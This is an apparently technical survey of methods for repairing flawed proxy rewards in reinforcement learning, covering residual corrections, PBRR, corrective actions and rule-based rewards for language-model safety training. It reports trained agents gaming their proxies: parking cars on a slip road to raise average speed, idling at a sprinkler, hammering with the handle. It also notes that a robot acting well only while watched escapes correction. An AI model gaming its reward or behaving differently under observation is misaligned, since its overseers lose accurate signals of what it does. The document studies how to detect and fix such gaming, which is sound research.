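This is the most realistic of the label budgets, since 400 comparisons take well under an hour at the pace Christiano and colleagues reported. However, the screen also displayed each segment's total true reward to help with close calls, and a project that needs labels wouldn't have this number. The volunteers often chose the lower-scoring segment, so they didn't simply follow the number, but it may have made their answers on ambiguous pairs more consistent than usual. The study also covers only one task, which has a clear definition of success. It doesn't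 test how well people can correct a proxy for something as subjective as a comfortable ride.

### Freezing the proxy or fine-tuning it

A reward learned from demonstrations is a neural network, so an engineer could continue training it on preference labels, as earlier work had proposed. Cao and colleagues tried this on the button-pressing task, switching from demonstrations to preferences after 400,000 steps, and success stalled at 20%. When they froze a reward learned from demonstrations and trained a correction alongside it, success reached 100%.

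To find out why, they measured the gradient of the reward network, which determines how much each training step changes its weights. It fell almost to zero as soon as training switched to the preference labels, so the network stopped learning. They attribute this to the change of loss between the two stages, from a squared error on demonstrations to the cross-entropy on preferences, because the gradients of the two losses differ in size and direction. A correction avoids this switch because it is a new network trained with a single loss throughout.

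The measurement is convincing evidence that this network stopped learning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning must fail. A sudden change of loss would be more likely to produce large, erratic gradients than vanishing ones. The first stage may have pushed the network's outputs to an extreme where its activation functions are nearly flat. If so, a new output layer or a different scale might have solved the problem. The evidence also comes from one task. Still, freezing avoids the need to diagnose the problem, and it works equally well for a proxy written as ordinary code, which has no weights to fine-tune.

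### When the proxy rewards the wrong thing

GPT-5's proxies were the best on the robot arms but slower than the leaning penalty on the walking robots. For the two-legged walker, GPT-5's proxy added the speed and posture terms, whereas the true reward multiplies them. We can calculate from the formulas what a walker gains by starting to move.

| Walker with an upright torso | GPT-5's reward (maximum 2) | True reward (maximum 1) |
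|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Moves at 0.2 metres per second | 1.006 | 0.333 |
| Moves at 0.2 metres per second, torso 4 cm lower | 0.996 | 0.331 |
| Walks at 1 metre per second | 2.000 | 1.000 |

When the walker first moves slowly, its true reward doubles, but the proxy reward written by GPT-5 rises by less than 1%. GPT-5 scored speed with a bell curve centred on 1 metre per second, and the curve is almost flat near zero. If the walker's torso dips by 4 centimetres as it sets off, its proxy reward is lower than when it stood still. The reward for walking is large, but the walker has to discover it by chance. The correction must therefore cancel part of the proxy before it can train the robot to move.

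Cao and colleagues attribute the slow learning mainly to GPT-5's formula, which gives half its maximum reward for standing still. That can't be the whole explanation, because standing still also gets the best possible score under the leaning penalty. GPT-5's height term probably matters too, since it penalizes the bobbing of a first clumsy step and the leaning penalty doesn't. Either way, the more detailed proxy did worse than a crude one that left the reward for speed to be learned entirely from the labels.

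The hardest test was the reversed proxy, which paid the robot for keeping away from the button. To see how the corrected reward could still succeed, suppose the original proxy p runs from −1 to 0. The correction receives −p as an input and only has to learn

$$g = 1 + 2p \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad -p + g = 1 + p$$

The result is the original proxy plus a constant. As p goes from −1 to 0, this correction goes from −1 to 1, the full range that tanh allows. A weaker correction could also reverse the ranking.

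The negated proxy dominated the reward for the first 30,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, after about 500 error-free labels from a program, the corrected reward ranked nearly all pairs correctly. The corrected reward also recovered on the door-unlocking task, but training was slower than with PEBBLE, so discarding the proxy would have been better. The result suggests that the correction can eventually overcome a bad proxy, but a pilot test is still worthwhile.

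### From simulation to a real arm

Cao and colleagues did all the training and labelling in simulation, where a program generated the labels from the true reward. They then ran the finished policies on a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed robot arm. A trial succeeded if the cube ended within 5 centimetres of the goal or, in the reaching task, if the gripper ended within 5 centimetres of the cube.

| Task | Simulated training steps | PEBBLE | Corrected proxy |
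|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 400,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95.0% |

(The paper gives 100 trials for each figure, but a hundred trials can't produce a rate of 33.3%. All the figures would fit 60 trials.)

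On reaching and pushing, the proxy mostly saved time, and PEBBLE nearly caught up. On Pick-and-Reach, where the arm has to grasp the cube and carry it to a goal, PEBBLE never succeeded at any checkpoint. The proxy for this task was just the distance from the gripper to the cube. It doesn't reward grasping or carrying, but it brings the gripper to the cube early in training, which makes the stored behaviour more likely to include the grasping attempts that a labeller would need to compare. The proxy may therefore help both by improving the reward directly and by changing which behaviour gets labelled.

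The experiment shows that the learned policies still work when moved to real hardware. It didn't test learning from people who watch a real robot, where each practice step takes real time and a bad policy can break something. The robot also got the cube's exact position from a camera system with printed markers.

### Replacing the labeller and revising the proxy

In CoRe, Ni and colleagues automate both the proxy reward and the correction, and keep revising the proxy. GPT-4.1 mini writes four candidate rewards in each of five rounds, and the one that agrees with the most preference labels becomes the new proxy. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, provides the labels by comparing videos. It also estimates how important each frame is, and these estimates weakly guide how training distributes the correction within a segment. Each term is limited to between -0.5 and 0.5, so neither automatically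 dominates the other.

In a hammering task, selecting rewards by task completion alone favours a reward that puts most of its weight on the nail's position, and the robot can then drive the nail in with the hammer's handle. Selecting rewards by agreement with preferences prevents this, because a judge who watches the video can see how the nail was driven in and reject the behaviour, which a program that checks only the nail would miss.

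Ni and colleagues tested each term separately, with three runs per task. The table gives success rates on four Meta-World tasks.

| Task | Written reward alone | Learned reward alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| Dial Turn | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Peg Insert | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100.0% |

The sum does far better than either part alone, which agrees with what Cao and colleagues found on similar tasks. It averaged 99.0% over seven Meta-World tasks, almost the same as the benchmark's own detailed reward at 99.3%. Eureka, which only uses a language model to write and revise code, averaged 75.5%. CoRe used 500 labels per Meta-World task and cost an average of 37 cents in language-model fees.

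The labels were poor. Gemini chose the video with more progress on the task 51.5% of the time, the wrong one 15.0% of the time, and otherwise chose neither. Since Ni and colleagues discard the undecided pairs, about 23% of the remaining labels were wrong. With 15% wrong labels, Cao and colleagues' best corrected reward succeeded only about half the time on an easy task. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cao and colleagues' faulty labeller also got obvious pairs wrong, which does more damage, whereas a vision-language model presumably makes most of its mistakes on close calls. The way Ni and colleagues select proxies may also help, because an average over hundreds of labels can identify the better of two formulas even when many individual labels are wrong.

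The resulting policies ran on a real UR5 arm for 20 trials per task. The arm hammered successfully in 80% of trials, compared with 35% under the best alternative. As with the Franka arm, all the learning took place in simulation.

### Keeping the written reward as a separate goal

Correcting a proxy means treating it as a faulty attempt at the true reward. Some robotics researchers instead treat the written reward as a legitimate goal that competes with people's preferences. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on the written reward and then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories. They learn a second reward from the answers and look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, which can't improve on one goal without doing worse on the other. Starting from a competent policy narrows the range of behaviour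 that people have to judge. They tested the method with real users on a robot that moves among people. Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, defends keeping the two rewards separate by arguing that a single reward can't capture most human goals.

Keeping the goals separate lets somebody change the balance between them later. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes Marta and colleagues' robot as moving smoothly between the written goals and people's navigation preferences, and applies the same idea to demonstrations. But somebody has to choose the balance, as Cao and colleagues point out. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a navigating agent on the environment's reward plus λ times a learned human reward, where the designer sets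 λ.

This formula looks like a corrected reward but can behave very differently, depending on how the human reward was fitted. A correction g is fitted with the proxy already in the sum, so it contains only what the proxy lacks. If the human reward is fitted to the labels alone, it approximates the whole true reward p + g, and adding it to the proxy counts the proxy twice:

$$p + \lambda(p + g) = (1 + \lambda)\left(p + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,g\right)$$

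The policy then behaves as if the correction were multiplied by λ/(1 + λ). In the yard, g subtracts 0.7 points per second of speeding, and the slow drive scores higher if the penalty exceeds 0.3. With λ = 1, the effective penalty is 0.35, which is just enough. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.23, and the car speeds again even though the human reward is perfectly accurate. This is the right outcome if the engineer wants to trade people's preferences against fast deliveries, but a mistake if speed was left out of the written reward by accident.

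### Correcting actions instead of rewards

People can also correct what the robot does. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) show a labeller a short segment of the agent's behaviour, and the labeller may pick a moment and name a better action. Training then raises that action's *Q-value*, the return the agent predicts from taking it in that state, above the Q-values of all the other actions by a fixed margin. The agent then practises on the proxy reward, which spreads the effect to other states, while the margin rule still applies so that the proxy can't undo the labels. To extend the labels to more states, training also treats the agent's current best actions as labels in unlabelled states.

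They tested this on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with labels on at most 1% of the steps. In Boxing, training on the proxy alone scored 2 points, and two ways of imitating the labelled actions scored 21 and 25. The combination scored 62, close to the 66 scored by the program that provided the labels. It still worked when the labellers' actions were random up to a quarter of the time.

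In a small motorway test with real people, the proxy only penalised crashing. With 500 corrected actions, the car learned to overtake at high speed, which it never learned from the penalty alone. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the corrections. The proxy and the corrections evidently each provided something the other lacked, but 500 corrections still left the crash rate far too high.

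Naming a better action is easier than designing a reward, and it shows exactly when something went wrong. In the yard, a labeller could tell the car to brake as it approaches a person. But this method produces no corrected reward that the engineer could inspect or use to train a different car. The current version also requires a short list of possible actions, so it suits choices like "change lanes" better than a continuous steering angle.

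A physical intervention can supply a preference label instead. When someone stops a robot arm and guides it along a different path, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat the new path as better than the robot's planned one, but not necessarily the best possible. They also rank the states leading up to the intervention. The robot's behaviour presumably got worse as the intervention approached, so earlier states should rank above later ones, perhaps after an initial peak. From 876 corrections by 120 people, they learned value functions, which estimate how good a person considers each state. Comparisons with the planned path were especially useful for inferring the person's goal, and comparisons from before the intervention worked well for predicting when people would step in.

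Wang and Fitzgerald don't start from a written reward, but an engineer could fit a correction to one using the same kind of data, which is pairs of paths from human interventions. These pairs concentrate on behaviour that bothered someone enough to intervene, which is where a proxy is most likely to be wrong. Both paths in a pair also begin in the same state, which removes one source of disagreement between labellers who judge by total reward and those who judge by regret. The drawback is that people intervene only in what they see, and a robot that behaves well while somebody is watching generates no labels.

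## Choosing which behaviours to label when the proxy misleads

When somebody stops a robot, the interruption marks the behaviour that needs a label. An engineer who collects preference labels has to choose the behaviours in advance, and a misleading proxy can make the obvious choice a bad one. Suppose the engineer trains the yard car on the written formula and asks people to compare the resulting drives, nearly all of which cross the yard at 20 metres per second. The engineer may learn which route people prefer, but will learn almost nothing about speed, because both cars in nearly every pair are speeding.

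Pairing each fast drive with a slow one would bring speed into the comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) on this idea. The slow drives come from a *reference policy*, a known way of doing the task that can be mediocre, such as a policy that imitates a few human drivers.

### Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy

PBRR starts with a correction of zero and repeats four steps:

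1. It trains a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. It runs the trained policy k times and the reference policy k times.
3. The labeller compares every trajectory from the trained policy with every trajectory from the reference policy, which gives k² labels.
4. It fits a new correction, starting from fresh network weights, to all the labels collected so far.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains why a reference policy makes a useful contrast. People who write a reward usually picture ordinary behaviour, where the reward works fairly well. On a motorway full of human drivers, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Training then produces behaviour that nobody pictured, where the relationship no longer holds. The paper therefore requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward only over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Under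 its definition, a trained policy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Each of PBRR's pairs thus compares behaviour that the proxy probably scores accurately with behaviour that it may score inaccurately. The policy is also trained to maximise the current reward, so the labels concentrate on behaviour that is both overrated and produced by training, the combination that Shang and colleagues identified as harmful.

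### A loss that lowers the overrated behaviour

When a label contradicts the proxy, as with behaviours A and B earlier, the correction can fit it by raising the preferred behaviour's reward or lowering the rejected one's. PBRR adds two penalties to the loss to favour lowering.

Let D₊ be the set of pairs that the original proxy ranks the same way as the labeller, and D₋ the set of all other pairs. With p and g again standing for totals over a trajectory, the correction minimises

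$$\text{cross-entropy}(p+g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D_+|}\sum_{D_+}\bigl[g(A)^2+g(B)^2\bigr] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D_-|}\sum_{D_-} g(\text{preferred})^2$$

When the proxy ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the λ₁ term keeps the correction near zero on both, on the assumption that the proxy's rewards for them are right. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the λ₂ term keeps the correction near zero only on the preferred trajectory. Neither term then penalises changes to the rejected trajectory's reward, so lowering that reward fits the label with the least penalty.

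Suppose the yard car can drive at 5, 10 or 20 metres per second. The labellers have compared only the slowest and fastest drives and always preferred the slowest, which the fit has to put 2 points ahead. Fitting the cross-entropy alone, starting from zero, splits the change evenly between these two drives.

| Speed | Proxy return | True return | Cross-entropy alone | With PBRR's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
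| 5 m/s | 8 | 8 | 9.75 | 8 |
| 10 m/s (never labelled) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 m/s | 9.5 | 6 | 7.75 | 6 |

Both corrections stop the car from speeding. But the cross-entropy alone raises the reward for the slow drive above the reward for driving at 10 metres per second, so the car copies the labelled example and never tries the better speed. Adding the penalties preserves the proxy's correct ranking of 10 metres per second above the slow drive, so the car chooses the better speed. A car that can drive at any speed would next try 19 metres per second, and the loop would have to lower the reward for that speed too, unless the correction generalises from one speed to another.

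Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shrink the penalties over time so that labels can eventually override the assumption that the proxy is too generous. They set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D₊. Once the proxy has ranked 100 pairs correctly, each weight is 0.1, which is large enough to decide between corrections that fit about equally well but too small to outweigh many labels.

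The penalties can also preserve a labelling mistake. If a labeller picks the fast drive by accident, the pair goes into D₊, and the loss pulls the correction for the fast drive back toward zero. The penalties apply only to the total correction along a trajectory, so the correction can add reward at some steps and remove the same amount at others without any penalty.

### Four proxies that lead to bad behaviour

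Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks that earlier researchers had used to study reward hacking.

In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population based on COVID-19 test results. The proxy covers health and the economy but leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns, so the trained policy keeps strict rules even when few people are infected. The reference policy imitates strategies that governments used.

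In the glucose task, the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin and hospital visits. The trained policy lowers these costs but leaves the patient's health at risk. The reference policy imitates a few demonstrations by a standard automatic controller.

In the traffic task, the policy controls a small fleet of autonomous cars joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The trained policy parks its cars on the slip road, which stops the cars behind them from joining and lets the motorway traffic flow freely. The true reward depends on journey times, and the blocked cars never finish their journeys. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which studied this task earlier, describes three kinds of faulty proxy: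 those that give the right considerations the wrong weights, those that measure a concept by the wrong quantity, and those that measure it over too narrow a domain. Using average speed to measure traffic flow is an example of the second kind.

The tomato task is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes by visiting them. On one square, a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the robot gets proxy reward for standing there. The reference policy was trained on an easier grid and waters only some of the tomatoes.

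The table gives median true returns over five runs from *Correlated Proxies*. That paper used an easier tomato grid and mostly different reference policies, so the figures show only roughly how far these proxies can mislead.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
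| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

One remedy that needs no labels, proposed in *Correlated Proxies*, is to penalise a policy for visiting states and actions that the reference policy seldom visits. With the best version and strength of the penalty, this closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about a fifth in the pandemic task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. This improves the worst case, but it too penalises distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy is mediocre, staying close to it limits how good the new policy can get, and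 straying further exposes the new policy to the proxy's errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reward has to change in this situation.

### Results on the four tasks

Each round of PBRR collected 361 labels in the tomato and traffic tasks (19 trajectories from each policy), 1,521 in the glucose task (39 from each) and 6,241 in the pandemic task (79 from each). A program produced all the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the true returns. It compared whole episodes except in the glucose task, where it compared thirds of an episode because whole ones used too much memory.

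Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods:

- training on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and no labels
- a from-scratch reward model that asks for labels where its five networks disagree most
- a from-scratch reward model combined with the penalty for straying
- Cao and colleagues' method, which fits a correction with the cross-entropy alone to pairs from the current policy
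- a correction fitted with the cross-entropy alone and combined with the penalty for straying

Some of the competing methods received extra help in the comparison. The from-scratch model that chose its own pairs could also choose trajectories from the reference policy, and the settings for the penalties for straying were chosen using the true reward.

In the main experiment, each method had three runs per task. After two rounds of labels, PBRR performed much better than all five alternatives on pandemic, glucose and tomatoes. On traffic, the from-scratch model that chose its own pairs performed about as well as PBRR. By the end of the label budget, no method outperformed PBRR on any task, and PBRR's policies were much better than the reference policy on all four.

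Some of the other methods reached PBRR's level with enough labels, but their performance often rose and fell from one round to the next. A small change in the reward can change the policy completely. Researchers who have the true reward can pick a good round afterwards, but those who need labels can't, so stability matters as much as the best score. PBRR was substantially more stable on every task except glucose.

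Three runs are few for results that vary this much, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more for PBRR and for each of the four alternatives that use labels. They dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the rest. PBRR was significantly ahead of every alternative at some point on three tasks, but not in traffic, and no alternative was significantly ahead of PBRR at any point after labelling began. The extra runs covered fewer rounds except in the tomato task, so the late results on the other tasks still come from three runs.

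Traffic may be the easiest of the four proxies to repair. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a different flawed traffic proxy, one round of labels was enough to repair it. A from-scratch model with a bonus for exploring uncertain states also matched PBRR in traffic after one round. In the other three tasks, the from-scratch model didn't catch up with PBRR in the early rounds, either with that bonus or with PEBBLE's early exploration phase. The researchers suspect that wide exploration works badly when most states are undesirable. For example, a model that learns to rank the many wrong doses for a patient learns little about the right one.

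PBRR needs fewer labels than its competitors, but two rounds of the pandemic task still take 12,482 comparisons. These would take 10 to 17 hours at the pace Christiano and colleagues reported for short clips, and nobody can judge a 192-step lockdown strategy that quickly. However, the 6,241 comparisons in a round involve only 158 trajectories. People could sort these trajectories instead, which would take about a thousand comparisons if their answers were consistent.

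The tuning would also be hard to repeat in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the network sizes and learning rates using labelled pairs that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. They tuned the from-scratch models the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a real project would have no such policy and might get worse results from either kind of reward model.

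### When labels on the policy's own behaviour fail

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that common rules for choosing pairs of segments to label, such as picking those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, often select behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Labelling such behaviour does little for the policy's training, so the paper recommends labelling recently collected segments instead.

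In the tomato task, following this advice alone fails. The robot earns true reward only the first time it visits each tomato. The best policy under the proxy is to go to the sprinkler and stay there, and three tomatoes happen to lie on the way. If a correction learns only from pairs of the robot's own trips, training goes as follows:

1. The robot learns to head for the sprinkler in every episode.
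2. The labeller compares two of these trips and prefers the one that watered more of the three tomatoes.
3. Both trips include a long stay at the sprinkler, so the sprinkler's bonus largely cancels when the model subtracts one total from the other. The label gives little reason to lower the bonus. The correction raises the reward for the squares near the three tomatoes instead.
4. The robot trains on this reward and returns to the same part of the grid. It never visits the tomatoes in the top half, so the next round of pairs is much like the last.

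More labels of this kind don't help, because every round compares one trip to the sprinkler with another. PBRR instead compares a trip to the sprinkler with a reference trajectory that waters three tomatoes elsewhere. The labeller usually prefers the reference trajectory, so training on PBRR's loss lowers the reward for what the robot did, including standing at the sprinkler. The proxy already rewards watering tomatoes, so once standing at the sprinkler no longer gets the most reward, the robot can get more by visiting all the tomatoes.

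PBRR's reference trajectories are not enough without its loss. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept PBRR's pairs but fitted the cross-entropy alone, the correction raised the reward along the reference policy's route. The robot began to follow that route instead of looking for the tomatoes on the right of the grid, just as the yard car settled for 5 metres per second. On all four tasks, this version was less stable and earned less true reward than PBRR. Methods that normally fit a correction with the cross-entropy alone needed more labels than PBRR even when given its loss, except in traffic.

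The from-scratch model failed differently. After 1,800 labels, it had been trained on many pairs in which the labeller preferred the trajectory with more tomato squares, and it learned to reward every step onto a tomato square. The robot then stayed at a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. The proxy's reward for tomatoes does not have this fault, and PBRR's correction leaves that reward mostly unchanged.

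Cao and colleagues' robot arms learned well from labels on their own behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxies in those experiments already led the arms toward their goal. Two visits to the sprinkler differ only in what happened on the way, but an arm that moves to the cube will sometimes touch it or push it the right way, so its attempts can differ in ways that matter to the task.

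That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the robot arms in Cao and colleagues' experiments recovered even from a proxy that rewarded it for keeping away from the button. The timing of the labels probably matters too. Cao and colleagues drew segments from a store that still held the robot's early behaviour, so the pairs included varied attempts from before the policy had settled. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy at length on each version of the reward before collecting labels, and by then every trip led to the sprinkler. An engineer without a reference policy might therefore get some of the same contrast by saving trajectories from early in training.

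Pairs from the same policy can still be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried using half of each round's labels on pairs of trajectories from the trained policy. This slowed improvement in the early rounds of the tomato and pandemic tasks and made the policy worse in later rounds of the glucose task, but in the pandemic task the mixture eventually outperformed ordinary PBRR. Once a policy has stopped doing anything obviously wrong, comparing it with a mediocre reference policy may provide little new information, while comparing two of its own trajectories can still distinguish a good strategy from a slightly better one.

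### One label instead of many

The theory includes a small example in which PBRR's choice of pairs saves many labels. An agent chooses once among n actions, each leading to a different outcome. The proxy ranks a poor outcome first and the truly best outcome second. The reference policy always chooses the truly second-best outcome.

PBRR compares the action the proxy scores highest with the reference policy's choice. The labeller prefers the reference policy's choice, and the correction lowers the proxy's top action below it. The best action now has the highest corrected reward, so PBRR finds the best policy after one label. A learner that compares actions at random makes no progress until it draws a pair that includes the proxy's top action. With n actions, each pair has a 2/n chance of including it, so the learner needs n/2 labels on average, or 50 when there are 100 actions.

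Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues constructed this case to suit the method. The labels contain no errors, a single overrated outcome hides the best one, and the competing learner ignores what the policy does. The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that they are common or that PBRR would beat a more sensible competitor by as much.

A slightly different proxy makes PBRR stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe such a case with four outcomes, and the numbers below are one set that fits their description. The reference policy always chooses outcome 3.

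| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first policy chooses outcome 1. The labeller prefers outcome 3, so the correction lowers outcome 1 below 2 points. The next policy chooses outcome 4, and the labeller prefers it to outcome 3. The proxy already ranked these two correctly, so the loss discourages any further change. PBRR stays with outcome 4 and never tries outcome 2, which is the best. If the proxy underrates an outcome so much that neither policy ever produces it, lowering overrated outcomes can't help.

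### A bound on the losses during learning

In such cases, the full algorithm can choose other pairs. It tracks every policy that could still be the best, given the labels so far, and measures how informative a comparison between any two of them would be. If the trained policy and the reference policy are both still candidates, and comparing them would be more than 1/C₁ times as informative as the most informative comparison, the algorithm compares them. Otherwise it uses the most informative pair. The engineer chooses the constant C₁.

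This fallback comes from *Dueling RL* (2021), which bounds an algorithm's *cumulative regret*, the total true return it loses over T rounds by trying policies other than the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adapt the proof. They assume Bradley–Terry labels and a true return that is a weighted sum of d known features of the trajectory, with limits on the size of the weights and features. If the effects of actions are also known, the cumulative regret grows no faster than

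$$C_1\, d\,\sqrt{T}$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the limits. The average loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero. They prove a similar bound for the case in which the algorithm also has to learn what its actions do.

These bounds match the earlier ones except for the factor C₁, so preferring the reference policy's trajectories is at most a constant factor worse than always choosing the most informative pair. The bounds are the same whether the proxy is nearly right or worthless, so they don't prove that correcting a proxy saves any labels.

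The theoretical guarantees also don't apply to the version of PBRR that produced the results on the four tasks. Nobody has a practical way to list all the policies that could still be best when the reward is a neural network, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set C₁ to zero, which switches the fallback off. They did test the full algorithm on three tiny random problems, each with six states and 729 policies. Over 50,000 rounds, the cumulative regret grew more slowly than √T. But in this test they fitted the correction with the cross-entropy alone and ruled out policies on much weaker evidence than the theorem requires. With the theorem's margin, the algorithm would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

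### Doing no worse than the reference policy

Without the fallback, PBRR has a different guarantee, which concerns where it ends up. If training on the corrected reward produces the same best policy two rounds in a row, that policy earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Labellers judge trajectories by how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour, as in the regret model, and never make a mistake.
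- They compare every trajectory that the trained policy could produce with every trajectory that the reference policy could produce.
- The corrected reward agrees with all of the labels, and training finds the best policy for it.

If the policy has not changed since the last round, labellers have already compared all its trajectories with the reference policy's. The policy is the best one under the corrected reward, so all its trajectories are optimal under that reward and none ranks below a reference trajectory. The corrected reward agrees with the labels, so the labellers didn't rank any of them below a reference trajectory either. Every trajectory of the trained policy is therefore truly at least as good as every trajectory of the reference policy, so the trained policy is also at least as good on average.

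This guarantee rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but it sets a low standard when the reference policy is poor. In the example with four outcomes, PBRR satisfies the guarantee with outcome 4, which is not the best outcome. The guarantee also does not cover a policy that keeps changing from round to round.

The experiments do not meet the assumptions because their labels are noisy and depend on total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that noise should matter little at first because the difference between a reward-hacking policy and a safe reference policy is obvious. The difference becomes less obvious as the trained policy improves and gets closer in quality to the reference policy.

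### Changing the reference policy, the proxy and the labels

PBRR seems to need little from the reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised network, performance hardly changed. They conclude that a reference policy is useful if it visits states that the trained policy doesn't, whether or not it does the task well. This makes the method much easier to apply, because a random policy is always available, at least in simulation, though it should not be used to collect trajectories from real patients. It also means that the guarantee explains little of the method's success, since it is easy to do no worse than a random policy.

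PBRR can also repair some *pessimistic* proxies, which give good behaviour too little reward. In one test, the proxy punished the robot for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible policy, though it needed more labels than with the original proxy. In a traffic test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the speed term from the true reward, and PBRR repaired the resulting proxy after one round. Presumably these repairs work because the cross-entropy can raise rewards as well as lower them as the weights on the penalties fall.

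In a third test, the pandemic proxy was the true reward with the penalty for critical cases cut to a twentieth. PBRR repaired this proxy with fewer labels than a from-scratch model needed. The smaller penalty makes the proxy reward at every step equal to or higher than the true reward, which is how Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define an optimistic proxy. The test therefore shows that PBRR can fix a wrong weight, but not that it can cope with a pessimistic proxy in a complex task.

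To simulate noisier labels, they divided the difference in true return by a temperature before applying the Bradley–Terry model. At a temperature of 2, a labeller who would have ranked a pair correctly 90% of the time does so only 75% of the time. In the tomato task, a temperature of 1.1 made no difference, but a temperature of 2 made the policy worse. They did not test labellers who sometimes get obvious pairs wrong. Such errors could be especially harmful here, because every label that wrongly favours the overrated trajectory strengthens the penalty against correcting its reward.

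PBRR failed when the proxy carried no information about the task. With a randomly initialised network as the proxy in the tomato task, it did not come close to the best policy. Lowering the rewards that the policy exploits works only if the remaining rewards favour useful behaviour. A random network has no underlying reward for tomatoes, so after each correction the robot moves to another arbitrary square. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning the reward from scratch in such cases.

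## Adding rule-based terms to a learned reward in language-model safety training

PBRR failed when its proxy carried no information about the task. Developers of language models seldom have that problem, because they usually have a reward model trained on many human comparisons to predict which answers people find helpful. This model works well on ordinary requests, but if someone asks for malware, it may score working malware above a refusal. In safety training, the reward model is the proxy, and the correction is a weighted sum of simple features that describe what an answer should and should not contain.

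### Rules in the training of Sparrow and GPT-4

DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules written in ordinary language. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how people judged whether Sparrow's answers broke particular rules. DeepMind trained a reward model to predict these judgements, then used it alongside reward models of people's general preferences to train Sparrow. People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

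For GPT-4, OpenAI instead used the model itself to classify answers to a subset of the training prompts, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). These classifications provided an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing safe ones. OpenAI computed the weights of this correction with the learned reward already included in the total, so that it would overcome the reward model's undesired preferences. OpenAI also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where the two rewards conflicted.

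### Turning a policy into features

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe such a correction in full. Their team at OpenAI started from an example policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy calls for one of three responses to each request:

- A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing else. It suits a request for malware.
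- A *soft refusal* declines more gently. Someone who asks about methods of suicide should get an apology that acknowledges how they feel, and encouragement to seek help.
- To *comply* is to answer as helpfully as possible. This includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a hateful sentence.

The researchers broke these descriptions into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. They had observed that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. A model called the *grader* reads the request and the answer, along with instructions and a few examples, and replies "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probability it gives to "yes" as a feature.

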